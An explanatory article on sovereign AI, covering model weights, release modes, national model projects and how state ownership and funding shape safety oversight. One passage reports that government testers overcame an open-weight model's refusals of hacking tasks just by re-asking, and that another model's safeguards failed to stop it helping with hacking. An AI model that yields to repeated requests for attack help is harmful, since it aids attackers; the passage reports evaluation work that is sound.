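# Sovereign AI and state control of domestic models: effects on safety oversight

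## How models are released and what safety oversight involves

Sovereign AI is a state's ability to build, run or govern artificial intelligence without depending on a foreign government or company, though governments disagree about how much of each it requires. Interest in it has grown as frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, have become more powerful. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, make these models. In 2026 both countries moved to control who abroad may use the strongest ones, while other governments, including South Korea's, sponsored their own.

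State control of AI models affects safety oversight, meaning the arrangements by which people test models, learn of their faults and stop them if necessary. A government that owns a model, or can block its release, may be able to force tests that a company would skip, but it may also be able to hide the results. Its power depends partly on law and politics, and partly on technical facts about what a model is and how its developer lets other people use it.

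### Weights, parameters and training compute

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes the weights as the part of a model that determines its output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

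Kimi K3 uses only a fraction of its parameters to process each token, a chunk of text of roughly a word or less. In a "dense" model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. In a mixture-of-experts model like Kimi K3, the developer splits much of the network into parallel blocks ("experts"), and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 896 experts, of which 16 are active at a time, so each token passes through 104 billion parameters, under 4% of the total. The other parameters must remain available because the next token may need different experts, but using fewer at a time reduces the computing power and electricity needed per token. Meinhardt and colleagues link the design's popularity in China to US export controls on advanced chips, which left developers there short of computing power.

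Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, explains where the 6 comes from. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations, or four, bringing the total to six. If the developer goes through the same data more than once, each pass adds to the training total.

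Two models from the Japanese research consortium LLM-jp show why the formula uses active parameters. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers trained both on about 10.5 trillion tokens. One is a dense model with 8.59 billion parameters, so its training took 6 × 8.59 billion × 10.5 trillion, or about 5.4 × 10²³ operations. The other is a mixture of experts with 32.14 billion parameters, of which 3.83 billion are active, so its training took about 2.4 × 10²³ operations. The mixture-of-experts model has nearly four times as many parameters but took less than half the compute. Using its total parameter count in the formula would overstate its compute more than eightfold.

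Developers often publish neither the size of a model nor the amount of data used to train it. The number of operations used in training can then be estimated by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the run achieved (typically 30–50% in large runs). The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a 688-billion-parameter model from South Korea's government-backed sovereign model project, gives the first two figures, with a planned run of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. Companies with closed frontier models tend to disclose less. For its most speculative estimates, including the one for OpenAI's GPT-4, Epoch AI allows an error of a factor of 31 in either direction. A rule that applied only above some number of operations would therefore depend heavily on what developers chose, or were required, to disclose.

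Grok-3, released by the US company xAI in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ operations. Its estimated compute is about 185 times that of the dense Japanese model. If the trend Epoch AI fitted continues, there will be around 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027.

### Why weights are hard to hold back

Training on that scale takes many chips, which are physical goods that a government can count and stop at a port. They are also unevenly distributed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

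A large model's finished weights can fit on a single drive. If a model has 2 trillion parameters and each takes up 2 bytes, the weights total 4 terabytes. A 10-gigabit line carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so at full speed it can transfer them in about 53 minutes.

Actual files can be smaller still. Moonshot AI stores Kimi K3's weights in a 4-bit format, which takes half a byte per parameter, and the download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The same line would transfer it in about 21 minutes, even though Kimi K3 has 40% more parameters than the hypothetical model.

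These are best cases for the person doing the copying. Real connections rarely run at their rated speed, and a company that guards its weights can cap the traffic that leaves its servers. A copy is also useless without machines to run it on. Dell's catalogue, for example, pairs Kimi K3 with a server built around Nvidia's B300 chips. Still, a few such servers are far easier to obtain than the hardware for a training run, and the size of the file alone offers little protection. US law can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, even if nothing crosses a border.

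### Three ways of releasing a model

Meinhardt and colleagues describe release as a gradient, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models that anyone may download. Three points on it matter most here. A developer can keep a model for internal use only. It can offer hosted access, so that customers use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. (That is less than open source in the strict sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the standard definition asks for.)

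The choice settles who holds four practical powers.

| | Internal use only | Hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | The developer | The provider | Whoever runs each copy; nobody sees them all |
| Withdraw the model | The developer | The provider, for every user at once | Nobody |
| Repair a fault | The developer | The provider, for every user at once | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies stay in use |
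| Cut off a country | Foreign customers have no access to lose | The provider, by refusing service | Nobody, once copies are abroad |

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, lists four safety measures available to the developer of a closed model: detecting and disrupting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses come to light, controlling who has access, and withdrawing the model. A developer who publishes the weights permanently loses all four. Filters and account bans work only for someone who controls access. Training a model to refuse harmful requests survives publication, but a user who has the weights can often undo it easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply without undoing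 this training, by asking again a few times.

A developer can also act before publication by leaving a dangerous skill out of the model. Moonshot AI says it did something like this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company reduced the hacking data before it released the weights. The effect seems to have been limited. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model did about as well on three new simulated networks as one that the US company Anthropic released in June 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro might have scored higher with the data left in, but there is no such version to compare it with.

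Kimi K3.1 Pro is also an example of a model changing columns in the table. Moonshot AI offered it in October and published the weights in November. A developer can move a model rightward at any time but cannot move it back. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, says that downloaded models have no "kill switch". Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still do some good after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

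Hosted access is often the responsible choice for a government worried about misuse, but it carries risks for a government that depends on someone else's model. The monitoring that lets a provider detect misuse also lets it see what a foreign ministry types. The provider can withdraw a useful model as well as a dangerous one, and its home government may be able to order it to do so. AISI lists two of these protections among the real benefits of open weights: no data goes back to the provider, and the provider cannot change or retire the model. Much of the dispute over sovereign AI arises because the powers that help a provider prevent misuse also let it see a dependent government's data and cut off its access.

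### Six functions of safety oversight

Safety oversight has six functions, and one of them is the power to switch a model off. A state may be strong in one function while neglecting another.

Testers run experiments to find out what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. AISI, for example, gives models 70 short hacking tasks, graded from novice to expert, and has them attack simulated company networks. One of these networks takes 32 steps to break through, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does similar work, and the two bodies examined Kimi K3 together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was well behind the leading US models at hacking and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping. If testers find such a gap before release,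 the developer can close it, but if the model is already open-weight, testers can only warn people.

Disclosure is what the developer, or the body that tested the model, tells everyone else. Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3 describes the architecture and gives dozens of benchmark scores, grouped under reasoning, coding, agentic work and vision, with no heading for misuse. Developers' own figures also need checking. Meinhardt and colleagues cite CAISI's finding that many leading models perform differently under independent verification than in the results their developers report.

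Incident reporting starts once people are using the model. Someone notices that it has caused harm, or nearly has, and tells a regulator or other developers. Who can notice depends on how the model is released. A provider that hosts the model can check its logs. With an open-weight model, the organization running the copy, such as a hospital or ministry, would have to report the incident, and the developer may never hear of it. If a company uses the model only internally, nobody outside the company could tell that a report was missing.

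Independent scrutiny is done by people who neither made the model nor answer to those with a stake in the result. A state laboratory that examines a model its own government paid for is testing it, possibly very well, but not independently. Open-weight models suit independent scrutiny better than hosted ones, since some safety research, including part of AISI's own, is impossible without the weights. Outsiders can also use the weights to show what a model can do. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which Epoch AI had GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Researchers who study a hosted model see only its answers, and the provider can close their account.

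The power to stop a model means being able to block its release, suspend its service or withdraw it. A company has this power over its own hosted models. A state may have it by law, through ownership, or informally because the company wants to avoid conflict with it. For open weights, the power ends when the weights are published, so anyone who wants to use it has to decide before then, based on the test results available.

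Recourse is the means to challenge such a decision. It might be sought by a developer whose release a government has blocked, a foreign customer who lost access overnight, or a citizen who thinks officials cleared a dangerous model. Recourse requires the decision-maker to give reasons and someone else to have the authority to overturn the decision. It is easy to omit from a list of safety measures because it provides no information about the model. But a stop order can be mistaken, or can serve trade policy in the name of safety, and without recourse nobody can correct it.

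### Where the strongest models come from

As of December 2026, the strongest closed models are American. In October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record on the index in November.

The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures a model's lag by counting the days back to when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind those models could be longer.

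The lag looks somewhat larger in hacking. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and Mantell and Stewart gave 6 to 7 months in October. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix the vulnerabilities those models find. A lag this short also limits what a state can achieve by restricting a hosted model. If the lag holds, an open-weight model with similar abilities will be available to download within a few months, and it may well come from another country.

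The United States and China develop far more significant AI models than any other country. Hedlin cites a count of those developed in 2025: 59 in the United States, 35 in China, and one each in France and the United Kingdom.

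## What governments mean by sovereign AI

### How the term spread

Few countries make strong models, so most governments rely on American or Chinese ones. Many have responded with plans for "sovereign AI", but they want different things from it. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), compares defining the term to nailing jelly to a wall and gives the following examples. The United Kingdom has a £500 million Sovereign AI Unit to promote growth and national security. Chile and Taiwan are funding domestic open models for the sake of cultural autonomy. France and Brazil are building their capacity to regulate AI, which they also call sovereignty.

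Governments were using similar language long before the current AI boom. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) recounts how China set out a policy of "cyber sovereignty" in a 2010 white paper and used it to justify state control over information online. The European Union later took up "digital sovereignty" as part of its effort to write global rules for the digital economy. By October 2023, a coalition at the UN's Internet Governance Forum had extended the idea to AI. *Sovereign remedies* (Ray, 2025), a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, quotes the coalition's definition: a country's capacity to "understand, muster and develop AI systems" while keeping control and self-determination over them.

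Nvidia, the dominant designer of advanced AI chips, popularized the term "sovereign AI" through a sales campaign. In November 2023 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Paris that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". He made the same case at a government summit in Dubai in February 2024, saying "You cannot allow that to be done by other people", according to BusinessLIVE's *Build sovereign AI infrastructure, Nvidia CEO advises countries* (2024). When the Emirati AI minister asked what he would do as the leader of a developing country, Huang recommended building infrastructure, which he called "not that costly" and "not that hard".

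A government that follows this advice will probably buy Nvidia chips. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Nvidia earns roughly $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue, from sovereign AI. It also lists 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported the building of "AI factories", its name for data centres designed for AI. Huang may still be right about the risks of dependence, but his company's interest in these sales makes him a poor guide to whether hardware is the best remedy.

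Nvidia has since become more reluctant to use the word. *NVIDIA CEO* (Caulfield), a post on the company's blog, was originally titled *Every Country Needs Sovereign AI* and had Huang describing "sovereign AI" in Dubai. The current version is titled *Every Country Needs AI*, and Huang describes "AI adapted for each country". The product is much the same, and *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in July the company was still urging countries to train models on local data and build locally owned AI factories as parts of a "national AI strategy".

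The US government now also uses the term "sovereign AI". Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) describes the Trump administration's offer to help other countries build sovereign AI with American technology. The partner countries decide how to configure the systems and which rules govern their use, while the chips, frontier models and cloud services remain American or under American control.

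### What the definitions ask for

In *What Is Sovereign AI?*, another post on Nvidia's blog, Lee defines sovereign AI as a nation's "capabilities to produce artificial intelligence" with "its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks". A country's "own" infrastructure must include whatever it has bought, since Lee's examples include supercomputers in France and Italy full of Nvidia hardware. Nearly every country imports chips, so a stricter definition would exclude almost all of them.

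Unlike Nvidia's definition, which focuses on production, other definitions focus on choice. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to "influence, develop and deploy" the technology "in line with national interests". (A middle power is a country with influence and money but no leading AI developer of its own.) Similarly, a Stanford HAI brief by Meinhardt and colleagues defines AI sovereignty as a state's capacity to "act deliberately and make independent decisions" about how AI systems are developed, deployed and governed, within a "spectrum of interdependent arrangements". An earlier HAI article emphasized being able to choose one's dependencies and rearrange them if necessary.

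The World Economic Forum's *Rethinking AI Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain, defines AI sovereignty as an economy's ability to build, use and regulate AI according to its own values, while keeping "strategic and operational control", flexibility and resilience. Economies are meant to achieve this by combining local investment with trusted partners abroad. The Forum has also used wording much closer to Nvidia's, about reducing reliance on foreign technology by developing AI at home. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, quotes that version.

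Writing for the Atlantic Council, Ray starts from law and defines sovereign AI as a way of developing and deploying AI in which the inputs "adhere to a state or political union's laws and institutional frameworks". The outputs should suit the local context, be secure and create value for the economy. Foreign suppliers can take part if they meet those conditions. CSET defines sovereign AI as an ecosystem of hardware, software and applications, together with the talent, capital, research, governance and security around them. This definition lists components but sets no point at which a country becomes sovereign. CSET would probably accept this, because it argues that real countries have only "partial sovereignty" and that policymakers need a language for it.

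The definitions differ most on imports. Under Nvidia's wording, every foreign component ought to count against a country. Under HAI's, one counts only if the country could not replace it or do without it. A government can therefore move from "dependent" to "sovereign" by switching definitions while keeping the same contracts. None of the six definitions mentions testing a model or reporting its faults, which also matters for safety oversight.

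### Four claims under one name

It helps to set the word aside and ask what power a government is claiming. There are four candidates:

- **Legal authority:** the state's own law governs AI used on its territory, whoever made it.
- **Ownership:** the state, or a company or institution under its law, holds a model's weights and may alter them.
- **Control of hardware and data:** the state can secure the chips, data centres and data on which models depend.
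- **Assured access:** the country can count on using foreign models, even if relations with the supplier or its government go bad.

A state can have any one of these without the others. German app stores can ban the Chinese model DeepSeek over data protection without anyone in Germany owning it. A state can also have legal authority without the machines being in its territory. *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI* (Li and Mueller, 2026) describes "digital embassies", which let a country keep data abroad under agreed legal protections, as Estonia does in Luxembourg.

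A state can also own some parts of an AI system without owning the others. A ministry that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented foreign servers owns its copy of the model but not the hardware. Taiwan is closer to the opposite case, because Tanner and colleagues rank it as a leader only in computing hardware, one of the ten layers into which they divide AI. The layers range from minerals and energy up to applications, governance and skilled people.

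Assured access is the easiest part of sovereign AI to overlook, because it doesn't require building anything. Meinhardt and colleagues describe OpenAI's programme for foreign governments as selling access rather than ownership. A country could have strict laws, its own weights and plenty of chips and still lack access to the best foreign models. None of those would have preserved a foreign customer's access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone.

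### Why governments want it

Governments give four main reasons for wanting sovereign AI, and each reason supports a different claim, or a different mixture of them.

Governments have two security concerns, which need different remedies. One is losing a service that the army or the electricity grid relies on. Assured access would help with that, as would keeping a weaker model on domestic servers as a fallback. The other is espionage, which a government can guard against much better by controlling the data and whoever runs the servers than by having a fallback. The British government's plans partly reflect this distinction. According to Chatham House, they separate computing capacity that is publicly owned or allocated, private capacity in Britain, and capacity reached through foreign partners. A government could then match each task to the degree of control that task needs.

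The economic case for owning models is weaker than it is usually presented. Japan's strategy responds partly to a sharp fall in its working population, but a country short of workers needs AI that does the work well, whoever made it. That is an argument for assured access rather than ownership. The World Economic Forum expects annual investment in AI applications to reach about $1.5 trillion by 2030, compared with at least $300 billion for foundation models, the general models on which applications run. Investment is not the same as profit, but the forecast suggests that much of the business will lie in using models. The economic argument for ownership is stronger where a country wants to sell models itself, or fears that a foreign supplier will raise its prices once customers cannot leave. HAI warns that a country pushing too far towards domestic production may fall behind the frontier and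 slow its own growth.

Language and culture give a more direct reason to hold weights. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, whose SEA-LION model handles Southeast Asian languages, complained that Western models have "a very particular West Coast American bias". The African Union worries that AI developed elsewhere may undermine its values. A developer needs a model's weights to correct such a bias thoroughly, because that requires altering the model, but it doesn't need to train a model from scratch or make chips. Some governments have a less attractive version of this motive, as Chatham House points out. They want control over what a model tells their citizens because they fear for the regime.

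Regulatory reach is the motive that most clearly supports legal authority. Ray explains that, without global rules, some governments believe they can hold an AI company to account only if it has a physical presence in the country. Hardware within their borders therefore gives them leverage over the company. Pursuing regulatory reach can also conflict with the other motives. HAI notes that strict requirements to keep data in the country may strengthen a regulator but limit research with foreign partners and even create new security weaknesses.

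Fear of dangerous models is largely missing from governments' reasons for seeking sovereign AI. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a June 2026 workshop, reports that debates about sovereignty rarely focus on catastrophic or large-scale threats, which many governments consider remote compared with dependence and economic growth. Even when Fable was suspended after the US order, the alarm abroad was mostly about an American "kill switch". The memo draws on one gathering of experts, not a survey of governments, but its account fits the definitions of sovereign AI. A state that builds up sovereign AI may gain powers useful for safety oversight without seeking them for that purpose.

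### Four hard cases

The table applies the four claims to arrangements that governments or suppliers might call sovereign.

| | Legal authority | Ownership | Hardware and data | Assured access to foreign models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National model fine-tuned from a foreign open-weight one | Yes | Of this copy, not of its successors | Only if it runs on domestic machines | No |
| Home-trained model on foreign chips | Yes | Yes | Partly: replacement chips need a foreign supplier | No |
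| Foreign closed model in a domestic data centre | Yes, but a foreign state may have some too | No | Partly: it depends on who runs the centre | Better, not assured |
| Strict law and no models | Yes | No | No | No |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, for instance on texts in a national language. It is the most common of these arrangements among known national projects. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Consensusdrift) reports that the index's first edition listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, including 50 language models. CNAS (2026) found that by mid-2026, most of the model projects that disclosed a base had fine-tuned a foreign open-weight model. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that Llama, from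 the US company Meta, appeared in 14 of 25 such projects.

According to CNAS, most countries would judge whether these models are sovereign by whether they can "run, modify, and govern a model domestically" without relying on a foreign company's servers or licence terms. A fine-tuned model can meet that standard, depending on the licence, but it doesn't meet a literal reading of Nvidia's definition, because foreign staff did most of the work on foreign data. In practice, this limits a government's control less than it suggests. Meta cannot take back a copy of Llama, but it can decline to publish the next version. The government can test the weights it holds as thoroughly as it likes, but if it finds a fault that came from the original training, it may be unable to trace the cause, because developers of open-weight models seldom publish their training data.

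A model trained at home on foreign chips appears more independent, though its developer still relies on a foreign supplier. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) treats this reliance as a weakness because the computing remains exposed to US jurisdiction. According to Tarre, Nvidia describes India's Sarvam more favorably, as built entirely on domestic infrastructure and running on Nvidia chips. Both descriptions can be right, because a country could keep running a finished model on the machines it already had after a ban on chip exports. But it could not expand or replace those machines, and so could not train a much larger successor. US export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer even without a ban.

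Vendors' claims about sovereignty are least reliable when a foreign model runs in a domestic data centre. The model may still be subject to foreign law, depending on who runs it. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data they store abroad. Nvidia nonetheless argues, in Tarre's account, that hosting and running AI locally means it can be subject only to local law. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues sensibly read such promises as an admission that the exposure exists.

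Changing who operates a cloud service helps protect data from foreign demands. In France, S3NS and Bleu run cloud services on Google's and Microsoft's technology under French control for this reason. Amazon's European cloud employs staff resident in the EU but gives less legal protection because Amazon still owns it. A change of operator does not give governments access to the inside of a closed model, however. Those that use OpenAI's models through its programme cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems. They may be able to shut down the data centre, but for testing they are in much the same position as any other customer.

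The last case is a country with strict law and no models. Ireland roughly fits, since Tanner and colleagues rank it as a leader in governance and in no other layer. Law can still give such a country some sovereignty. Brookings reports that access to the European market has changed how large US technology companies behave, although the same article says of Europe that "regulation without independent capability is dependence management". Law can influence a foreign supplier that wants a country's customers, but it works less well for a small country whose market the supplier could give up. It also cannot make a company stay. China's restrictions drove out Google and Yahoo, which suited a government with domestic replacements. A country without replacements can exclude a dangerous model, but it risks having no good one.

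### Can any state be self-sufficient?

Tanner and colleagues argue that it is "structurally infeasible for almost any country" to avoid the gaps in partial arrangements by owning everything AI depends on. AI needs a long chain of inputs, and at several points a few companies or countries control the supply. Chips are the clearest example. According to the World Economic Forum, four manufacturers in three economies take about 90% of the world's revenue from making chips to order. A state with ample electricity, data and talented researchers could still be unable to train a large model if it could not buy from them.

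Cost is the other obstacle. Brookings reports that five US companies expect to spend a combined total of more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The EU's programme for very large AI data centres offers up to €10 billion of public money and is meant to attract another €20 billion of private investment. Huang's phrase "not that costly" may be true of a modest language model, but it is badly wrong for frontier models.

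Chatham House concludes that full self-sufficiency in AI is impossible even for the United States and China. Tanner and colleagues rank China as a leader in all ten layers, yet US export controls have left its developers short of advanced chips. American companies rely on chip-making equipment, materials and memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea.

The Brookings Institution, which published Tanner and colleagues' report with a Brussels think tank, lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC among its donors, all of which would lose business if countries stopped importing. The report says that donations did not influence its findings, and the concentration of chip manufacturing is easy to check. There is more reason for caution about the alternative it recommends, "managed interdependence", because that would leave most of those companies' sales in place.

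The usual reply to the impossibility argument is that sovereignty is a matter of degree. Tanner and colleagues call it a spectrum, CSET writes of "partial sovereignty", and Brookings recommends "modular sovereignty", in which countries pool expensive things such as large training runs but keep control of how they use the results. This reply seems right, though incomplete. For example, domestic servers that can keep hospitals running through a cut-off are worth having even if all their chips are foreign.

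Treating sovereignty as a matter of degree invites a single score, which would hide where a country is vulnerable. A country with good law but no hardware would fail in different emergencies from one with hardware but no law. HAI warns that this softer notion of sovereignty can give a government a false sense of security while its suppliers keep the real leverage. It recommends that governments say why they want to reduce a dependency and in which layer. They could also say who or what might take their control away, since a company's bankruptcy, a US export order and a cut undersea cable call for different precautions.

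Some governments still pursue the stronger version. South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI in June 2025. Its lead strategist called for "full-stack" sovereignty, with no critical part depending on a foreign company or government, according to Chatham House. Brookings notes that the country still depends on American processors, models and cloud services.

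## Control through ownership, funding and purchasing

A government can steer a developer without passing a law by owning the company, funding its training, deciding who else may invest, or becoming a major customer. An owner can appoint managers, order a test or postpone a release. A funder can attach conditions to its money and withhold the next instalment. A state that screens investment decides who else gets shares and inside information, and sometimes whether a company may move abroad. A customer can exert influence only through its contract, but a contract with the US military can be a powerful tool.

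Ownership, funding and purchasing also cover matters that regulators often miss, such as where a model's weights came from. Their shared weakness as safety oversight is that they give the state a stake in the model it is supposed to watch.

### South Korea's competition for chips

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched its national model project in 2025 with five teams and a target of about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The main prize is computing power. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry reduced the field to those three teams in August and promised about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of the year, up from around 768 in the first. According to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (An [안], 2026), a Korean-language record of the ministry's briefing, renting the chips for six months would cost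 about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, or 120 billion won in all.

The project was meant to produce Korean models, and in January 2026 the teams and their critics disagreed about what training a model "from scratch" required. Naver Cloud had used a vision encoder, the component that turns images into numbers a language model can process, with weights from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry allowed teams to borrow open designs but expected them to start from blank weights and do the training themselves, and it eliminated Naver Cloud. A critic also accused Upstage of deriving its model from a Chinese one. In response, Upstage showed outsiders its training logs and intermediate versions of the model, and the critic apologized.

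The ministry's cutoff was sensible, because faults in borrowed weights are hard to trace. But training a model from scratch in Seoul does not make it safer. Upstage gave outsiders a kind of access that safety researchers rarely get from a developer, but it did so to settle a question about the model's origin.

Safety played a much smaller part in the scoring. In the second round, benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert assessments for 35 and user evaluations for 25. The benchmark points came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of capability tests, and from tests by a Korean government agency. Safety had no category of its own, although the ministry praised LG's model for "reliability and risk management", so at least some assessors must have considered it. The ministry did not publish itemized scores. According to An, an official said differences between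 the scores could be misread or put a company at an unintended disadvantage.

That secrecy mattered to Motif Technologies, the eliminated team. Lee's *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026) reports that Motif's model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 37 for Upstage's, 35 for SK Telecom's and 31 for LG's, yet came last overall. The ministry said that Motif had done less well on usability. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores and criteria, and the ministry promised to rule within 15 days. In October the same three teams were still in the competition.

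The low usability score may have been fair. A model can do well on an index and still be awkward to use, and the gaps between teams were small in every category. The ministry had asked Artificial Analysis whether any team had tuned its model to the tests, and the firm found no evidence of systematic memorization. But outsiders cannot check the rest of the ministry's reasoning, and they could not detect either a usability failure or a safety failure hidden in the expert scores.

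The project's future is now uncertain. Lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) reports that the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 and plans to start a separate programme for frontier models in March. The new programme will have 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), about 39 times the value of the chips for the current half-year. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, cited cybersecurity threats as one reason for it, and officials say that Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed how fast AI was advancing. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that companies and public bodies will use the older project's models once a better Korean one exists.

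### Switzerland, the Gulf, India and the United Kingdom

Other governments have chosen quite different arrangements. The sums in the table are not directly comparable, because some cover a model and others a whole national AI programme.

| | State's role | Public money | Models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Funder and judge | 120 billion won in chips for half a year; 4.7 trillion won planned for frontier models | SK Telecom's A.X K2: 688 billion parameters | Three teams left; two finalists due in February 2027 |
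| Switzerland | Developer, through public universities | Time on a public supercomputer | Apertus: 8 and 70 billion | Released in September 2025 |
| Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Owner | State funds and research budgets | Saudi ALLaM: 34 billion; Emirati Falcon: up to 180 billion | Released; both states are now building large data centres |
| India | Funder and supplier of chips | 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.2 billion) for the whole AI mission | Sarvam: 30 and 105 billion | Released in 2026 |
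| United Kingdom | Investor | £500 million | No national model | Backs British AI companies |

Apertus is the most open of these models. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre built it, and they published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. Chatham House says it was designed to be as easy to audit as possible. Mozilla's survey showed that few other developers disclose as much about their training data.

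Switzerland has less to lose from openness than OpenAI would. A public university has few trade secrets to protect, and Apertus, with 70 billion parameters, gives an attacker little that stronger open-weight models do not already offer. Apertus shows that public funding can lead to disclosure, but it is therefore weak evidence about what a state would disclose if it owned a frontier model.

State ownership is clearest in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns the developer HUMAIN, and a research institute of the Abu Dhabi government makes the Falcon models. Such an owner could order any safety test and see every result, but whether it does depends on what it wants from the company. Chatham House reports that Saudi Arabia aims to be a global leader in AI by 2030 and to attract at least $20 billion in investment, and that the UAE has committed $200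 billion to AI infrastructure. Both governments would find it hard to announce a serious fault in their own flagship models while courting investors. Publishing weights, as Abu Dhabi has done with Falcon, partly offsets this problem by letting outsiders look for faults themselves.

India's budget gives a rough idea of its priorities. When the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, it set aside about 4,563 crore rupees for computing capacity and about 20 crore, or 0.2% of the mission's total budget, for "safe and trusted AI". Developers may still test their models at their own expense, and testing costs far less than training. But a funder that subsidizes chips on this scale could have asked for substantial testing in return.

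The British government invests in companies through its Sovereign AI Unit and has not tried to build a national model. Chatham House says fully homegrown AI would be economically and practically unrealistic for the country. A separate body, AISI, tests models, mostly foreign ones in which the state has no stake. This division of work is better than South Korea's but incomplete, because both bodies belong to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The division will matter more if AISI ever has to report that a company in the unit's portfolio has built something dangerous.

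### China's limits on investment and departure

A private start-up can escape some state control by moving abroad or selling itself to a foreign company. China has been making both harder. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) reports that the government introduced rules in June to restrict outbound investment and expand export controls. Restrictions on outbound investment can also affect foreign funding, because Chinese start-ups have often raised it through a holding company abroad.

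The best-known case is Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. It moved its headquarters from China to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. According to FDD, Chinese authorities were still investigating in July 2026 whether its efforts to leave China had broken export control law. Whatever the outcome, the investigation gives other founders in China more reason to stay on good terms with Beijing from the start, since moving to Singapore may not end Beijing's interest in their companies.

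The United States also restricts these investments. Under Treasury rules in force since January 2025, American investors must report certain stakes in Chinese developers whose models took more than 10²³ operations to train, and may not invest in those whose models took more than 10²⁵. The dense Japanese model described earlier, at about 5.4 × 10²³ operations, would have exceeded the reporting threshold had it been Chinese. Both governments are worried about foreigners acquiring technology and know-how, and neither set of rules requires developers to do any testing.

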